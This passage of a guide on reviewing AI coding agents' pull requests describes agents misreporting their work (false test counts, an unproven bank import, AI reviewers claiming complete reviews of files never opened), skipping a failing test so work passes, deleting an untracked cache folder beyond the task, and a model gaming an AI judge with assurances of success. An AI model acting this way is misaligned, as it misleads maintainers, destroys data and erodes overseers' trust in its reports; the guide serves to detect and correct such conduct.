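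Yang and colleagues cite the example of Qwen-AgentWorld, a system that predicts what a software tool would output. During training, it learned to add assurances of success to its predictions, and its scores from an AI judge rose while its accuracy did not. But they also cite a test with an older model as the judge, in which fixed persuasive answers with no information about the task won less than 1% of comparisons. Confident language alone therefore does not always persuade an AI judge.

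No experiment described here shows that rewards caused the false claims in coding agents' reports. To study the problem, Yang and colleagues propose showing a judge three reports on identical work. One overstates the result, one is accurate and one is so cautious that it withdraws claims the evidence supports. The judge should give the work the same score each time and give the accurate report the best score for reporting. The cautious report matters because a reward for avoiding false claims could otherwise teach agents to report as little as possible.

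The discrepancy matters more to a reviewer than its cause. Anyone can check whether the report gives 215 passes while CI shows 214, but showing that the agent lied requires evidence of what it knew, such as reasoning in the session record that acknowledges the skipped test and plans to hide it.

### Checking the report

1. Split the report into separate claims. "I fixed the parser, all tests pass and the import works" contains three, and each needs different evidence. Include claims inside tick-box lists, commit messages and any summary that the agent added to the repository, since a later developer or agent may rely on those without seeing the session. A statement that the agent reviewed its own code is also a claim.

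2. Cross off what CI already answers. If CI runs the full test suite on the submitted commit, the agent's sentence about the suite adds nothing, and the reviewer can read the result in the CI log. The time is better spent on checks that CI does not run. These might include an import of real data, a speed measurement, a look at the page in a browser, a trial database migration or a deployment. An agent's explanation for a failure also belongs here, because CI shows that a test failed but not why.

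3. Find the command, the result and the commit for each remaining claim. The command shows what the agent checked, and the tool's output shows what happened. Agents often test files before committing them, so there may be no commit to match. In that case, look for any edit between the run and the final commit. For a deployment, find the version that the service itself reports.

4. Compare the wording with the result. The categories in Yang and colleagues' study suggest what to ask. For a claim of success, which parts and conditions did the check cover? For a cause, did the agent rule out other explanations? For a number, what did it count? A narrow result can support a narrow claim, so the solution may be to change the sentence and keep the work.

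5. Rerun what matters. A reviewer need not repeat every command, and a wrong count of to-do files may do no harm. Claims about security, stored data or a live service deserve a fresh run, as does any claim that decides whether to merge. Use the final commit and keep the complete output.

6. Mark each claim as supported, contradicted or unproven. A missing record counts against a claim only if the reviewer knows that the record is complete and that the action would appear in it. Otherwise the claim is unproven.

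Applied to the `parse_amount` report, these steps give different verdicts on the two statements:

| Claim | What the records contain | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "all 215 tests pass" | The CI log shows 214 passed and 1 skipped | Contradicted |
| The agent imported a sample bank file and the totals matched | No import command, file name or totals in the session record | Unproven |

The claim about 215 tests could not have been true of this code, because the skipped test fails when it runs. An accurate sentence would have been "214 tests pass, and I skipped `test_rejects_decimal_comma`, which fails with the new code". The maintainer could then have found the fault without reading the diff.

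The session record shows that the agent deleted `imports_cache` to get a clean run of the program. That is consistent with an attempted import but doesn't show that one took place. The reviewer should ask which file the agent used and where the output is. If nobody can produce them, the agent or its user should remove the claim from the report or repeat the import.

Repeating it is better here because CI does not cover the import. The reviewer should run the submitted commit on a copy of a bank file that includes amounts like "12,50" and whose correct total is known. A file that contains only amounts like "1,234.50" would give matching totals even with the comma fault, so the agent's claim could be true without showing that the import reads "12,50" correctly.

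## How to divide the checks between people and tools

Running every check on the `parse_amount` pull request would take a reviewer longer than writing the change by hand. Few projects would have time to do that for every pull request from an agent, so a team has to decide which checks to automate and which need a person.

### How much review agents' changes get

The AIDev pull requests come from 116,211 repositories, according to Dautovi and Wu. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) cites data from more than 10,000 developers showing that teams with high AI adoption came to spend 91% more time reviewing each pull request. It also cites a project where one developer, working with an agent, opened as many pull requests in three days as in the previous three years.

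*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 agent pull requests from AIDev's more popular repositories and found that 61.4% had no recorded review by either a person or an AI tool. Including those that only AI tools reviewed, about 84% show no human participation. Some later work mistakenly cites 61.4% as the share without human review.

In repositories with both kinds of pull request, people visibly took part in reviewing 30.1% of the agents' and 30.8% of the humans', so the figures above don't show that people neglect agents' work in particular. But about a quarter of their comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, compared with 1.6% on humans' pull requests. Duma and colleagues also could not see silent approvals, so someone may have carefully read some of the "unreviewed" changes.

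Few merged changes need a follow-up fix, but agents' changes need one somewhat more often than people's. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues counted fixes made within 30 days and found that half of them came in the first week. When an agent had made the original change, the same agent opened 69.6% of the fixes and people opened 27.4%.

Changes that will need a fix are hard to identify at merge time. Most of the signals that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues examined looked almost the same in pull requests that later needed a fix and those that didn't. Within a repository, however, a pull request with ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the odds of a later fix, so a long series of commits is a reason to look more closely.

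### Whether reviewers judge agents' code too favourably

Huang, Jaisri and colleagues (2026), in *More Code, Less Reuse*, suspect that plausible-looking code makes reviewers less vigilant. They compared each new function in 617 pull requests to crewAI, a Python project, with the project's existing functions. They scored each pull request by the highest similarity they found, where 1 means practically identical. Agents' pull requests averaged 0.287 and humans' averaged 0.153, which suggests that agents more often rewrote something the project already had.

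The researchers then ran an emotion classifier on review comments from a wider set of 3,858 Python pull requests. Most comments were neutral, but those on agents' work showed less anger, disgust and fear than those on human work.

A reviewer's tone is weak evidence of leniency, because a reviewer can reject a change politely and may see no point in being angry with a program. Huang and colleagues also didn't check whether the reviewers had noticed the duplicated functions.

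In surveys, reviewers say they are stricter with agents' work than with people's. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) asked 239 practitioners the same questions about human and AI pull requests. 64.9% reported less initial trust in AI pull requests, and 61.1% said they required more evidence for them. If part of a change remained uncertain, 43.9% would block an AI pull request and 19.4% would block a human one. Reviewers may be less strict in practice than they say they are.

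Behavioural evidence doesn't show that reviewers are more lenient with AI-generated code either. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment in which 385 developers judged code revisions labelled as human or AI work. The label had no statistically supported effect, but the developers accepted more of the incorrect revisions when the code was complex. This evidence supports asking for smaller and simpler changes more than it supports telling reviewers to be harder on agents.

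### What AI reviewers catch

Many teams add an AI reviewer that reads each change before a person does. Shen and colleagues tested three Claude models as reviewers on 90 agent-written patches for Django, all of which had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. Based on stronger tests and a later recheck of the labels, 55 of the patches were classed as wrong and 35 as correct. The models could read the repository, run commands and write their own tests. They ran at different "effort" settings, which control how much work a model does before it answers.

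| Reviewer and effort | Wrong patches accepted (of 55) | Correct patches rejected (of 35) | Average cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, low | 37 | 2 | $0.044 |
| Opus 5.5, medium | 26 | 2 | $0.095 |
| Opus 5.5, high | 25 | 2 | $0.120 |
| Sonnet 5.5, high | 27 | 3 | $0.047 |
| Haiku 5.5, high | 28 | 4 | $0.008 |

Suppose one in six passing patches is wrong, which is about the rate the stronger tests found for Django. If a team merged only the patches Opus accepted at medium effort, the share of wrong patches would fall from 16.7% to 9.1%, so an acceptance is weak evidence that a patch is correct. About two in three of Opus's rejections would be right, which makes them well worth reading.

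The reviewers may be better than the table suggests. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, a language model judged that the original issue did not require the behaviour the patch failed to provide, so accepting some of them may have been reasonable. On the other hand, Opus could reproduce much of the official fixes from memory, which it could not do for a private project. That memory may not have helped in this study, since the reviews that drew on it accepted wrong patches more often. Two of the three researchers work for Trust My Bot, whose software runs an AI review before every push, although the results are not favourable to that kind of review.

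*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 174 pull requests, each of which had introduced a defect that the project later fixed. The best reviewers found about a third of these defects and nearly half of the severe ones. The projects had merged all of these pull requests, so the defects had already got past whatever review people gave them. The models tested are older than the current best, and the AI reviewers did not run any code, though one commercial product may have, since its workings are not public.

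That product, Gemini Code Assist, found only 8.1% of the defects, although AI judges rated 78.0% of its comments as useful. A team that picks a tool because its comments seem sensible may therefore get one that misses most defects. Pereira and colleagues advise testing tools on known defects first.

AI reviewers also miss much of what people notice. In *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026), eight models given only the diff detected between 15% and 31% of the issues that human reviewers had raised, and they did worse when given more context.

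### Reviews that leave files unread

An AI reviewer can also claim to have read files that it never opened. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) introduces OverclaimBench, a benchmark that measures this. It has five review tasks: a security audit, an infrastructure review, a release check, a set of mathematical proofs and a software team's backlog. Every tested model is able to take in all of a task's files at once.

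The researchers tested 12 models, with 20 runs per task. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code tasks, which left 1,140 runs. Each prompt asked the agent to report how it had scoped its review, and the researchers checked the session record to see what it had read. They counted a file as read if the agent or any of its helper agents had seen even one line that appeared in no other file.

Even by this lenient standard, the agents left at least one requested file unread in 67.9% of runs. Of those 774 incomplete reviews, 80.4% were misleading because the agent either claimed the review was complete or did not disclose the gap. The rate ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna.

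The files also contained planted defects, and the researchers recorded which ones each agent reported.

| What the agent did | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Read something from every file | 366 (32.1%) | 32.4% |
| Left a file unread and disclosed the gap | 152 (13.3%) | 76.8% |
| Left a file unread and did not disclose it | 213 (18.7%) | 42.0% |
| Left a file unread and claimed a complete review | 409 (35.9%) | 58.2% |

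Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects at 1.8 times the rate of agents that read something from every file. The unread files are the likely reason, because agents reported 83.2% of the defects whose evidence they had fully read and 1.8% of the others. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed even more defects, but their users knew that part of the work still needed review.

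Asking for more thorough work doesn't solve the reporting problem. In another 1,200 runs with six of the models, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited helper agents. Requiring them led to more complete reviews, but 83% to 100% of the incomplete reviews were still misleading, depending on the model.

The rates probably overstate the problem for a small pull request. An agent reviewing the four files in the `parse_amount` change has much less to skip. Smyth and colleagues made their tasks demanding by spreading evidence across large collections of files, because simpler tasks did not reliably produce the behaviour. None of the tasks involved reviewing a diff, and a language model judged the agents' statements about coverage.

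To catch files that an AI reviewer never opened, a team can use the researchers' method, a script that compares the list of changed files with the files whose contents appear in the reviewer's session record and reports any that are missing. The script shows only that the reviewer opened the files, and 17.8% of the runs that opened every file covered less than half of the lines.

### Which checks go to whom

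| Who does it | Checks |
|---|---|
| A script | List the changed files; count skipped tests; find removed assertions; run the original tests on the final commit; confirm that the AI reviewer opened every changed file |
| An AI reviewer | Suggest edge cases; look for existing functions that the change duplicates; point out edits with no clear purpose; compare the work report with the session record |
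| A person who knows the intent | Decide whether the task justifies a changed test or an extra file; settle ambiguous inputs; judge actions outside the repository; decide whether to merge |

A script can detect that an assertion was removed, but a person has to decide whether the task made it obsolete. A test or a person reading the code also needs to confirm any suggestion from an AI reviewer.

Some review comments depend on knowledge of the wider project. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* found that 6.5% of 92,042 comments on agents' pull requests named existing code outside the change, such as a function the agent should have used. The method misses many such references, so the true share is probably higher. An AI reviewer with access to the repository may also find such a function, but someone who works on the project is more likely to know whether it suits the purpose.

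Dautovi and Wu's tool, VeeReview, offers a way to look for gaps in the evidence. It borrows from the V-Model, an engineering scheme that pairs each level of design work with a matching kind of test. The tool marks a pair as "matched" if a pull request contains both the work and its check, and as "build-only" if the check is missing. Applied by hand to the `parse_amount` pull request, the four pairs look like this:

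| Work | Matching check | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Acceptance evidence | A test covers "1,234.50", but the agent skipped the test for "12,50" |
| System design | System test | The new logging level affects the whole program, and nothing checks the effect |
| Architecture | Integration test | The upgraded library might affect the importer, and no record shows an import |
| Module design | Unit test | The new line came with a new test |

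VeeReview applies a fixed rule to the last pair and would mark it as matched because the diff contains a test, regardless of what the test checks. It uses a language model for the other three. When Dautovi and Wu repeated the analysis on the same pull requests, the rule always gave the same answer, but the model's answers changed in 26% to 39% of cases. The model's answers also agreed poorly with human labels, so for now the pairs are more useful as questions for a reviewer than as an automatic score.

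### An order of review

It makes sense to start with checks that take little effort and can settle the review on their own. This order is based on reasoning rather than an experiment.

1. Run the scripts. Confirm that CI ran on the latest commit, then collect the file list, the skip count, the removed assertions and the result of the original tests.

2. Compare those results with the task text. If the task doesn't justify a failing original test or a disabled one, the pull request can go back to the agent at once. Send all the scripts' findings together, to avoid a separate round for each.

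3. Look in the session record for actions outside the repository. Do this even if the code is going back, because lost data or an exposed password can't wait for a corrected version.

4. Check the behaviour. Someone who knows the intent reads the central change and tries boundary inputs on the old and new versions. The AI reviewer's findings can suggest further inputs.

5. Check the claims in the work report that affect the decision to merge.

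After a correction, start again from the first step, since the new commit may have new faults.

*Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (2026) describes a design workshop in which practitioners proposed a similar sequence for large AI-generated changes. Reviewers would start with an overview, then look at whole files, and then at individual pieces of code. The practitioners also wanted a tool to mark changes to rarely edited files and lines as riskier.

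How much checking a change needs depends on how much harm a mistake could do, how soon someone would notice it and how easily they could undo it.

| If the change is wrong | Examples | Depth of review |
|---|---|---|
| Someone notices quickly and reverts it | An internal help page, a throwaway script | Steps 1 to 3 |
| Users meet a fault but lose nothing lasting | A search filter, a page layout | All five steps, with a few boundary inputs |
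| It can damage accounts, stored data, security or a live service | `parse_amount`, a login check, a database migration | All five steps, a run through the real entry point, and a second person who knows the system |

The number of changed lines is a poor guide to this. The one-line `parse_amount` fix could put wrong amounts into the accounts for weeks.

### The verdict on the example

The scripts are enough to reject the `parse_amount` pull request. With the original test file restored, `test_rejects_decimal_comma` fails, and nothing in the task justifies the new result. Because the program handles money, the reviewer completes the other steps too and then replies to the agent:

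> I can't merge this. The new code reads "12,50" as 1250, but you were asked to leave other input alone. Please make these changes:
>
> 1. Delete commas only when they separate thousands in an amount with a decimal part, like "1,234.50". "12,50" and "1.234,50" must raise an error, as before. Keep rejecting "1,234" until the maintainer decides what it should mean.
> 2. Remove the skip marker from `test_rejects_decimal_comma` and leave the test as it was. Add tests for "1.234,50" and "1,234".
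> 3. Restore `logging_setup.py` and the lockfile. If the project needs the library upgrade, propose it in a separate pull request.
> 4. Correct your report. CI shows 214 tests passed and 1 skipped. For the bank import, give the command, the file and the output, or remove the claim.
> 5. You deleted `imports_cache`, which wasn't part of the task. List anything in your session record about its contents, and don't delete any other untracked files.

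The repair pattern suggested earlier accepts "1,234", so the agent has to make the decimal part compulsory by removing the pattern's last question mark. The reviewer also writes to whoever ran the agent, because that person may have a backup of `imports_cache`. The corrected version should change only two files and pass every original test with none skipped. Before merging it, the reviewer imports a bank file with a known total to check that the amounts are correct and that a row containing "12,50" causes an error.

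### Three objections

Human authors also skip tests and leave unneeded code, and METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the human patches that their own projects had already merged. A team should therefore apply the same checks to the code whoever wrote it. Agents' work differs partly in its volume and partly in who can answer for it. A colleague can usually explain why they disabled a test, but an agent's session may be over and its user may never have read the code. In Rahman and colleagues' survey, 29.3% named unclear ownership as a main reason to pause the review of an AI pull request, twice the share who named it for human pull requests. Having a named person who has read the change and will maintain it solves much of this ownership problem.

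Others object that full checking cancels the time saved, and it can, especially when a reviewer has to work out the solution again to trust it. Respondents in the same survey more often reported partly reimplementing difficult logic when an AI had written it. Reviewers can reduce the work by checking less where a mistake would do little harm and by leaving repetitive checks to scripts, which cost almost nothing per change once someone has set them up. An AI review costs about ten cents, though someone still has to read its findings. For a small change with high stakes, full checking does cancel the time saved. A maintainer who knew `parse_amount` could have written the correct version in less time than this review takes, and should do so next time.

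Better tests would help, but they would not make review unnecessary. Shen and colleagues found that strengthened tests reject 18.6% of the 14,446 agent patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified. But when they rechecked 60 of the patches labelled wrong, they decided that eight were correct and had been rejected mostly because the stronger test required a detail that the issue never mentioned. Someone who knows the intent still has to decide what the tests should require. Tests of the code also can't show that the agent deleted a folder or invented an import.

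The objection is strongest when the requirements are complete and a trusted version exists for comparison, for example when an agent rewrites a function that must behave exactly as before. In such cases, thoroughly comparing the two versions can replace most of the code reading. The `parse_amount` project also partly supports the objection because it already had the test it needed. A CI rule that blocks new skip markers until a person approves them would have stopped the pull request before anyone opened the diff.
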